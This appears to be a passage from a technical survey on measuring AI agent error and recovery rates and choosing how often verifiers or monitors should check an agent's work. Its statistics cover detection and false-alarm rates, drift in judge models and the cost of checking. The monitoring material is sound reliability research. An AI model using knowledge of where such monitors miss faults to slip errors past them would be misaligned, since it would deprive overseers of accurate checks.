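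Metering each stage separately shows which stages use the most tokens. *LatentSift* (2026) chooses the best of 16 attempted software fixes. It filters out weak attempts first, which reduced the number its final verifier had to read from 16 to about four. The verifier's tokens fell by 79%, but the total fell by only 49%, from about 600,000 to 305,000 per task. Three quarters of the remaining tokens were spent on writing tests, which the filter hardly affected.

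### Checking in the background

An agent doesn't always have to wait for a check to finish. *Sherlock* starts the next stages of a workflow while the verifier is still checking the output of the previous one. If the verifier confirms the output, the system keeps the new work. Otherwise, it discards everything that depended on the output and continues from the corrected version.

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, a step takes 10, and 80% of checks leave the output unchanged. If the agent waits, each check delays it by 30 seconds, so c in time is 3. If the agent carries on, it completes three more steps during the check. It loses time only in the 20% of cases where the check changes the output, when it discards those three steps and is 30 seconds behind. The average delay falls to 6 seconds, and c in time to 0.6. The discarded work adds an average of 0.6 step-costs to c in money, plus the cost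 of any checks already running on those steps. *Sherlock* lets the user limit how much work to risk.

Continuing while a verifier runs is worthwhile only if verifiers seldom change the output. In *Sherlock*, 60% to 80% or more of outputs usually stayed the same for instruction-following, coding and mathematics, but for tool use the share fell as low as 10% with some verifiers. For instruction-following and tool use, *Sherlock* avoids a rollback if the corrected text overlaps enough with the original, a comparison that takes under 0.05 seconds. Text overlap does not show whether two programs or calculations are equivalent, so for code and mathematics *Sherlock* discards the work done in the meantime if the verifier changes the output.

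The table shows how much background checking shortened the time to a result on *Sherlock*'s three test sets. The last column compares the 99th-percentile times, which only the slowest 1% of workflows exceed.

| Test set | Unverified result, mean | Verified result, mean | Verified result, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
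| LiveCodeBench (code) | 62.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |

*Sherlock*'s headline saving of up to 48.7% is the mean for verified results on the coding tasks. The saving was less than a third on the other two sets. The method also works only for steps that the system can undo, so an agent has to wait for the check before it sends a payment or an email.

### Long tails

On OMEGA, the mean saving was 30.6%, but the slowest workflows gained almost nothing. Sah and colleagues report token counts with a similar long tail. For the small model GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with a planner and verifier, the mean was 130,000 tokens per run, the median 81,000 and the 95th percentile 355,000. Long runs use more tokens because they have more steps, more rejections and a longer history to reread at each call.

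The mean is the right figure for a monthly bill, and also for k*, because the formula for k* minimises average cost. A typical run here costs 38% less than the mean. The mean would be a poor spending limit per run, because it would cut off the long runs in which the verifier had the most to correct. The 95th or 99th percentile is more useful for setting a deadline.

A long tail also makes the mean hard to estimate. The 5% of these runs that used the most tokens account for at least 14% of all tokens, and a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of including none of those runs. Adding the planner and verifier multiplied the median token count by 1.9 and the 95th percentile by 2.8, so a trial on short tasks would underestimate how many tokens checking adds on long ones.

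An average can also mislead if it includes runs that the check won't be used on. The final verifier in *LatentSift* used an average of 22.9 thousand tokens per call over all attempted fixes in one test set, but 18.9 thousand on the fixes that survived the filter, which were shorter. Multiplying the overall average by the number of calls on surviving fixes would have overestimated the verifier's token use by about a fifth.

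## How far estimates differ between methods, tasks and models

Labelled recordings can give a much higher error rate than success curves for the same agent, mainly because the labels can include mistakes that the agent repairs. When both methods count only fatal errors, their results can be close.

The runs in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) can be used to compare two ways of estimating the rate of fatal errors per step. The study ran seven models from 2025 in three agent programs on 89 command-line tasks, and 610 of the 1,794 usable runs (34%) succeeded. Annotators marked the error that determined the failure in each of the 1,184 failed runs, and this error came at step 12 on average. The published totals imply that successful runs took about 22 steps. The labels give an estimate of 1,184/(1,184 × 12 + 610 × 22), or 0.043 fatal errors per step. Outcomes and run lengths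 alone give −ln(0.34)/22, or 0.049.

The rate of all errors is much higher, because 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent repaired. If only 29% of 22-step runs contain no repaired error, agents make repairable errors at a rate of about −ln(0.29)/22 = 0.056 per step. Adding the fatal errors gives about 0.10 per step, of which the agents repaired 57%. The recovery rate links the two figures:

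fatal error rate = error rate × (1 − recovery rate).

Here the formula gives 0.10 × 0.43 = 0.043. An analyst who has only labels can use it to predict how often runs fail, provided the recovery rate was estimated from similar errors.

### How often agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues measured recovery directly in *When to Intervene?* (2026). Two language models marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered if the agent later reached a state in which the problem was gone. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports recovery for 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into working web pages, using figures from a language model that read the transcripts. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports recovery for a small model on customer-service and tool-calling tasks.

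| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop programs | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop programs | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop programs | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Designs to web pages | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Designs to web pages | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Designs to web pages | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Customer service and tool calls | 18.7% |

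The rows are only roughly comparable. The website recordings had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries. The Qwen3-8B figure counts each wrong step, and one mistake can cause several wrong steps. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may recover more often.

The number of fatal errors in a run depends on how many errors the model makes as well as the share it recovers from. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer, so it left 0.31 errors per run unrepaired, compared with 0.35 for Sonnet 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about twice as many errors per run as Sonnet 4.5 (1.9 against 1.0) and left three times as many unrepaired.

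Recovery rates depend largely on whether the agent receives a sign that something is wrong. In *LH-Bench*, 71% of the errors were failed tool calls, which usually return an error message. Agents recovered from all 11 build errors, where the compiler reports what is wrong, but from only one of six configuration errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to a program in stages and used hidden tests to check whether each stage worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error. Assuming a 70% recovery rate for errors that agents repair only 5% of the time would make the estimated fatal rate about a third of the true rate.

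*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) showed the same effect by experiment. Six models each worked on 24 multi-step tasks in which a tool failed once per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which nothing had gone wrong, so 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value.

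The formula is only approximate because it treats every unrepaired error as fatal and every repaired one as harmless. In the runs that Duan and colleagues labelled, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they had repaired every marked error, 18.0% when they had repaired some, and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Evidently some unrepaired errors did not matter, and some runs failed for reasons the labels missed. If outcomes are available, it is safer to estimate the fatal rate from them and use the labels to find out what went wrong.

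Some studies define recovery as success at the whole task after a fault, which also counts tasks the agent could not have done even without the fault. Sah and colleagues report success rates from near zero to 21% for runs with at least one blocked action, but their agents also often failed when no action was blocked. *UndoBench* (2026) addresses this by measuring recovery only on tasks that the agent completes when no fault occurs.

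Even that comparison needs repeated runs, because results vary without any fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agreement with a fault-free run stayed within this variation after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

### Which rate belongs in which calculation

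A single check at the end of a run can catch only the errors that the agent has not repaired, so its benefit depends on the rate of fatal errors. At a rate of 0.043 fatal errors per step, 38% of 22-step runs should succeed, which is close to the 34% that did. Using the rate of all errors instead would give an expected success rate of 10%.

A check on every step also flags mistakes that the agent would soon have repaired. The number of flags and retries therefore depends on the rate of all errors, while the number of runs the check saves depends on the rate of fatal errors. Using the fatal rate for both would leave out more than half of the retries and so underestimate the cost.

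When choosing how many steps, k, to leave between checks of the agent's state, the error rate to use depends on how quickly the agent repairs its mistakes. Duan and colleagues found a median repair time of two steps on desktop tasks. If every repair takes two steps, the only repairable errors still present at a check are those from the last two steps. Their expected number is the same for every interval of two steps or more. They therefore raise the cost of each of these intervals by the same factor and don't change which has the lowest cost, so the best interval, k*, depends only on the rate of fatal errors.

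In the terminal runs, successful repairs took a median of five steps. With c = 1, the best interval is 4.3 steps at the fatal rate and 2.6 at the rate of all errors. Both intervals are shorter than a typical repair, so most repairable errors would still be present when the check ran. The rate of all errors would therefore be the better choice.

### The same agent on the same tasks

An agent's score also varies between runs with identical settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two agent programs at two temperature settings on the 500 software tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each task ten times in each configuration, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose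 its most probable next word. With typical variation, detecting a real difference of two points between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole test set for each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36.

These figures describe repeated runs on fixed tasks. An estimate of the error rate on future work also depends on which tasks happen to be in the sample. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs using the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. All tasks are equally hard for the agent if ρ is 0, while a ρ of 1 means that it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others.

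The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of ρ. Running in one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the 500 tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its score would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.0 points, so differences between tasks account for about three quarters of the variance. The same calculation for the other configurations gives widely scattered values of ρ, with a median of about 0.5.

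An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied.

### Separating noise from a real difference

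Zhao's results show why this matters for intervals. Under the same settings, Zhao measured two failure rates, 1.8% and 5.4%, in steps 19 to 24 of 24-step chains. Each rate came from eight runs on each of 100 fresh tasks.

Suppose 750 of the 800 runs in each experiment were still correct after step 18, so that about 14 failed in the first and 41 in the second. If all runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

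√(0.018 × 0.982/750 + 0.054 × 0.946/750) = 0.0096.

The difference of 0.036 would be 3.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 comparisons. An analyst might conclude that something about the model had changed between the experiments.

But the eight runs of a task are not independent. Five or six very hard tasks could account for all 41 failures, and two for the 14. One sample of 100 tasks could easily include two such tasks and another five by chance. With m runs per task, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 4.5 and the standard error becomes 0.020. The difference is then 1.8 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 0.5 comes from coding tasks, so it is only a plausible guess here, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level for any ρ above about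 0.4.

Large effects are still detectable under the same calculation. The rise from 1.8% to 13.4% when the task continued to step 48 is about four standard errors, even with the larger variance.

An analyst can account for the clustering without knowing ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. The analyst draws as many tasks as the sample contains, with replacement, keeps every run and step of each task drawn, and calculates the error rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the error rates form the interval. Resampling single steps would treat 1,000 steps from ten tasks as 1,000 independent observations. Kraishan resampled tasks for this reason. In the reanalysis of METR's data, Zhao resampled families of related tasks, since an agent that fails one variant of a task will often fail the others.

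The bootstrap can't account for hard tasks missing from the sample. If the 14 failures in Zhao's first experiment came from two tasks, about one resample in seven would contain neither task, and the interval would still provide little information about how common such tasks are.

For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks improves the estimate of the average rate more than repeating the same tasks. With ρ = 0.5, eight runs on each of 100 tasks carry as much information about the average rate as 178 independent runs, while two runs on each of 400 tasks, the same total of 800 runs, carry as much as 533. Running each task twice rather than once is still useful because it shows how much outcomes vary within a task.

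### Checks on new tasks and new agents

The best check also varies by task. *Sherlock* scores each verifier by the accuracy it adds minus a penalty for its cost, and the best-scoring verifier differed even between tasks of the same category, such as two sets of coding problems. *Sherlock* therefore trains a separate program to pick the verifier for each step, and needs example runs with known answers from every new domain.

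Duan and colleagues tested the same four monitors on three agents, with all the monitors running on GLM-5.3-Flash. One monitor was a plain prompt, and the other three followed the published methods AgentForesight, Sentry and Wink. Each monitor read up to five steps ending at an error and predicted whether the agent would repair it. In the table, d is the share of lasting errors that the monitor flagged and f is the share of later-repaired errors that it flagged, both calculated from the published scores.

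| Monitor | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (d / f) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (d / f) | Kimi K2.5 (d / f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57% / 19% | 57% / 13% | 44% / 22% |
| AgentForesight | 34% / 7% | 43% / 8% | 11% / 8% |
| Sentry | 38% / 13% | 57% / 13% | 17% / 11% |
| Wink | 55% / 22% | 43% / 13% | 17% / 32% |

On Kimi K2.5, Wink flagged repaired errors more often than lasting ones. But the test sets contain only 53, 23 and 18 lasting errors, so the plain prompt's drop from 57% to 44% could easily be chance. Wink's drop from 29 of 53 to 3 of 18 is less likely to be, although it is also the most striking of several comparisons. A value of d measured on one agent is therefore a starting guess for another.

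Measuring everything separately for each task type and agent leaves few cases in each group. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves the smallest groups furthest. If x of n errors in a group recovered and the overall recovery rate is μ, the pooled estimate is

(x + Mμ)/(n + M).

M is the weight of the overall rate, measured in cases. It is small when the groups really differ and large when most of the spread looks like chance. For the nine error types in *LH-Bench*, μ is 0.703 and a standard estimate of M is about 13. The table applies the formula to four of the types.

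| Error type | Recovered | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 278 of 419 | 66% | 66% |
| Syntax error | 30 of 33 | 91% | 85% |
| Build error | 11 of 11 | 100% | 84% |
| Configuration error | 1 of 6 | 17% | 53% |

The pooled recovery rate for build errors is more believable than a rate of 100%. The pooled rate for configuration errors may be too high, because vague error messages make recovery harder. More data would be especially useful for a group that differs this much from the rest. The same pooling formula works for per-step error rates and detection probabilities.

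### After a change of software

The agent program that runs a model can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in their own minimal agent program and 34.9% in another, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. Measured as −ln(success rate), the fatal hazard per task was 2.3 times as high in the second program. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 19% of the terminal tasks in one agent program and 40% in another.

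Checks can change with less warning. Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge in August 2026 and again in October, after an update to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The prompt, the model and the recorded runs were the same, and the temperature was zero. Recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs, down from 33. It repeated its earlier decision on only 289 of the 400 runs.

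The judge that saw every step made the same decision before and after the same update in 392 of 400 cases. This is probably because its input contained evidence of most faults, whereas the reply-only judge was often guessing, and a small numerical change can change a guess. Hosted models can also change over time. In the citation tests described earlier, the false-alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7 doubled between May and September on the same entries.

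It is therefore worth keeping a fixed set of recorded runs with known faults, along with their clean versions, and repeating the check on them after every change of model, prompt, tools or serving software. Comparing the check's decisions run by run reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. To re-estimate ε, the analyst can compare the old and new agents task by task on the same tasks, so that easier tasks are not mistaken for a better agent.

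## How accurate the estimates must be

An error rate measured on one sample of tasks, or in one agent program, can easily be wrong by a factor of two for another. A mistake of that size hardly affects the best interval between checks. It can matter much more when estimating the share of errors that a check misses, or when deciding whether to check at all.

### A wrong error rate

We can use the interval formula to calculate how much a wrong estimate of ε raises the cost. The table is for a true error rate of 0.05 and a perfect check with c = 1. An analyst who estimates a different rate chooses the best interval for that estimate, but the resulting cost depends on the true rate.

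| Believed ε | Chosen interval (k) | True cost per step | Extra cost compared with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14 | 2.20 | 43% |
| 0.0125 | 8 | 1.70 | 10.5% |
| 0.025 | 6 | 1.59 | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.53 | – |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1.56 | 1.3% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1.66 | 8.3% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.11 | 37% |

The losses stay small partly because the best interval varies only with roughly the square root of ε. Total work also changes little near its minimum, where the work saved by checking less often and the extra rework almost cancel. Going from four steps to five lowers the checking factor, 1 + c/k, by 4% and raises the average number of attempts by 5%. Four steps is the best interval for any ε between 0.04 and 0.0625.

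When errors are rare and check costs are small, the cost per step is close to 1 + βk + c/k. The overhead is βk for rework plus c/k for checking, and these two terms are equal at the best interval k. If the interval is wrong by a factor r in either direction, one term grows by that factor and the other shrinks by it, so the overhead rises by a factor of (r + 1/r)/2. If the estimate of ε is off by a factor of two, the interval changes by a factor of about 1.4 and the overhead rises by 6%. For an agent with ε = 0.001, the overhead at the best interval is about 6% of the cost of a step, so a fourfold mistake in ε raises the total cost by less than 2%.

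Failure records from supercomputers support this. *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, by El-Sayed and Schroeder, simulated checkpointing using logs of 23,600 node failures on 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. When the estimated mean time between failures was off by a factor of two, the wasted time stayed within 5% to 10% of what accurate estimates gave. Errors in the estimated time to save a checkpoint had similar effects. Failures on these machines did not occur at the constant rate that Young assumed, but the interval from his formula usually wasted almost as little time as the best fixed interval.

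In *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026) made a similar calculation for a year of jobs on the Frontier supercomputer. Intervals about five times too long or too short lowered the machine's efficiency by 5%. Under the square-root rule, the estimated failure rate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 25 to cause an error that large in the interval. Estimates for agents must be more accurate when mistakes are frequent and checks cost as much as steps, as in the table.

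Underestimating ε by a factor of two looks worse in the table than overestimating it by the same factor, mostly because of rounding to whole steps. Without rounding, either mistake would raise the average cost by about 3%. For larger mistakes, underestimating really is worse. An analyst who greatly overestimates ε will at worst check every step, which raises the average cost by 37% here. One who greatly underestimates it may leave very long segments, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with segment length. With a single check at the end of a 100-step run, the average cost would be 171 step-costs per step.

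Jones, Daly and DeBardeleben (2012), in *Application monitoring and checkpointing in HPC*, also found that efficiency is relatively insensitive to this estimate, but they seem to give the opposite advice. They suggest that it may be better to overestimate the time between failures, which means underestimating the failure rate. This is probably because they compared equal percentage errors. If the true time between errors is 20 steps, a 50% overestimate gives 30 steps, which is wrong by a factor of 1.5, while a 50% underestimate gives 10 steps, which is wrong by a factor of 2.

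Setting a budget requires a more accurate estimate of ε than choosing a check interval does. An analyst who believes the rate is 0.025 chooses an interval that costs only 3.4% more than the best one, but forecasts 1.36 step-costs per step when the actual figure is 1.59. An analyst who believes the rate is 0.005 forecasts 1.15 when the actual figure is 2.20.

### Wrong values of d and f

No choice of interval makes up for a wrong estimate of the detection probability. Suppose the agent retries each step until a check accepts it, with ε = 0.05, f = 0.1 and c = 1. An analyst who believes that d is 0.8 expects 79% of 20-transaction ledgers to be correct. If d is really 0.5, only 56% are. The analyst would not notice the mistake from a rise in cost, because a check that misses more errors causes fewer retries, and the cost per accepted step falls slightly, from 2.31 to 2.27.

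The quantity to estimate accurately is 1 − d, the share of errors that the check misses. If d is 0.78 instead of 0.80, 10% more errors get through. If d is 0.96 instead of 0.98, the same two-point difference doubles the number that get through.

A wrong f mainly affects the cost. With one check per segment, an f of 0.3 instead of 0.1 adds 29% at every interval.

The effect is much larger if each step has to pass several checks. Suppose an analyst wants fewer than 5% of 1,000-step runs to fail, and believes that d is 0.8 and f is 0.1. Under Zhao and colleagues' formulas for independent checks, five checks per step are enough. The expected cost is 10.7 step-costs per step, and 2.8% of runs should fail. If f is really 0.3, each correct attempt has only a 17% chance of passing all five checks, so the cost rises to 37.6. The failure rate rises to 9.5% because wrong attempts make up a larger share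 of those that pass. Setting a limit on false alarms in advance, as Sadhuka and colleagues do, reduces this uncertainty, but the analyst still has to measure d.

### Decisions that can flip

An interval can be slightly wrong, but a check is either worth adding or not. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse this choice for a chain of stages that pass work to one another. A stage receives faulty work with probability μ and makes an error of its own with probability g. A check catches inherited faults with probability d, and a faulty output carries a penalty λ. The check pays for itself if

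price of the check < λ(1 − g)μd.

The factor 1 − g is there because catching an inherited fault is no help if the stage then makes its own error.

Suppose the penalty is $10, g is 0.05, d is 0.8 and the check costs 30 cents. The check is worthwhile if μ is above about 4%. At a true μ of 5%, it prevents 38 cents of expected damage per item, but an analyst who estimates μ at 3% would value it at 23 cents and leave it out. That mistake costs only 8 cents per item, because the true value is close to the threshold. If μ were 20%, leaving out the check would cost $1.22 per item. A rough estimate is enough when the expected benefit is several times the price of the check, or a small fraction of it. More data is useful when the benefit and the price are close and there are many items.

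The detection probability can also change during use. In Anand and Singh's model, a cheap check relies on a shared tool that sometimes degrades unnoticed. If degradation doesn't affect how often the stages fail, the best policy uses the cheap check only while the probability of degradation is low enough, then switches to another option, which may be no check. Suppose the check costs 15 cents and catches 80% of faults when the tool is sound and 20% when it is degraded. With the other values as before, the check is better than no check until the probability of degradation reaches 81%. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make checks less attractive, and Anand and Singh chose its rates and prices themselves.

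The choice of which items to check can also reverse. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates error rates for nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A verifier with a 2% error rate can overrule the majority in about a quarter of cases.

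| Agents' error rate with bad evidence | Final errors, checking close votes | Final errors, checking at random | Final errors, best choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Close votes are the best ones to check at 80%, but at 90% the agents often agree unanimously on the wrong answer, so it is better to check unanimous votes first. An analyst would struggle to tell 80% from 90%, because bad evidence affects only one case in ten. Checking a few unanimous votes as well as close ones would show whether the unanimous votes are as reliable as they look.

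In the same model, checking every case can be worse than checking none, but only under extreme conditions. If the verifier is always wrong when the evidence is bad, the error rate is 11.80% with checks and 11.57% without. If it is right in just 3% of those cases, checking helps slightly, before counting its cost.

### A forecast tested on GPT-6 Astra

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported the most complete test so far of predicting results from inputs estimated beforehand. They reused the 16-step arithmetic chains from their test of the interval formula and added the measured cost of a yes-or-no check. They compared five policies: no checks, voting among repeated answers, checks on single steps, checks on segments, and a combination of step and segment checks. The aim was to keep the share of failed chains at or below 10% at the lowest cost.

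Calibration on separate chains gave ε = 0.049 and c = 0.874. The researchers fixed their selection rule before the test, and it chose a segment check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and averaged 25.2 step-costs per chain, with a 95% interval of 24.1 to 26.4. The forecast was also 25.2, and no other policy that met the target had a lower average.

The simple interval formula gives only 23.8 with the same inputs. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss the difference, but it probably arises because the formula assumes a perfect check, whereas they calibrated the check's error rates and used them in their forecasts. A false-alarm rate of about 5% would account for the whole difference. The one failed chain also suggests that the check was imperfect, since a perfect one would have caught every error.

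Choosing the right interval required only a rough estimate of ε. According to the simple formula, four steps has the lowest cost of the intervals that divide a 16-step chain evenly for any ε from 0.023 to 0.079. The cost forecast is a stricter test of the estimate, because the predicted cost of checking every four steps rises from 21.4 to 27.1 over that range. Forecasts for longer stretches without a check were less exact. The researchers predicted that 44.8% of unchecked chains would be correct, and 51 of 100 were, a difference well within chance. In the experiments with a perfect check, the predicted number of attempts per segment was within about 1% of the measured number for four-step segments, but 7% too high for 16-step segments.

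The task was much easier to check than most agent work. Before each check, a program combined the segment's multiplications and additions into a single calculation, and the researchers did not count this work in c. Checking four steps was therefore about as simple as checking one. Few other tasks allow this shortcut, so in longer segments c would usually be higher and d might be lower.

Forecasts of failures on new chains were considerably better when they accounted for the sharp differences in error rate between states of the chain than when they used the average rate everywhere. The average was still good enough to choose the interval and predict its cost.

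### Limits on a varying error rate

An analyst who knows only a range for ε can still put limits on the cost. In the earlier example, if ε stays between 0.03 and 0.07 whatever has happened before, checking every four steps costs between 1.41 and 1.67 per step. These limits hold even if errors are dependent across steps or attempts, because the chance of getting four steps right is always a product of four factors, each between 0.93 and 0.97.

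The best interval is five steps at a constant error rate of 0.03 and three steps at 0.07. An interval of four steps costs only about 1% more than the best choice at either rate. The analyst can therefore choose four steps with confidence, although the total cost may vary by 18%.

The limits on ε must also hold on retries, where they are most likely to fail. Suppose an agent gets 5% of transactions wrong every time it tries them and the rest right every time. Its average error rate is 0.05, but a segment containing one of the failing transactions never passes the check, so the agent would retry forever. If rerunning failed steps shows that the same ones keep failing, a person or a different model should take over after a few attempts.

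### How many errors to observe

The precision of ε depends on how many errors the analyst has seen, and only indirectly on how many steps. If errors are rare and independent, their number varies by about its square root from sample to sample, so the relative standard error of ε is about 1/√m for m observed errors.

| Errors observed | Relative standard error of ε | Steps needed if ε = 0.05 | Steps needed if ε = 0.001 |
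|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 16% | 800 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 2,000 | 100,000 |

A sample with ten errors is usually enough to choose a checking interval. With a true ε of 0.05 and c = 1, 200 steps contain ten errors on average, and about 99% of samples that size would lead to an interval that costs at most 7% more than the best one. The estimated cost of checking every four steps has a standard error of about 7% with ten errors and about 3% with 40. Errors that cluster in a few tasks provide less information than the table implies, so the sample should cover many tasks.

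The same rule applies to missed errors. An analyst who sees ten misses knows the miss rate, 1 − d, to within roughly 30%. Seeing ten misses takes about 50 faulty items if d = 0.8, but about 500 if d = 0.98. Once an analyst has seen ten or twenty of the agent's errors, further labelling is often more useful for measuring d, because a mistake in d directly changes the estimate of how many errors get through.

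Mohammadi's step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but f could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the judge's precision would be 100% at the observed rates but only 55% if f were 3.6%. Lowering the upper limit on f to 0.5% would take about 740 clean runs without a false alarm, and precision would then be at least 90% if the estimate of d is right.
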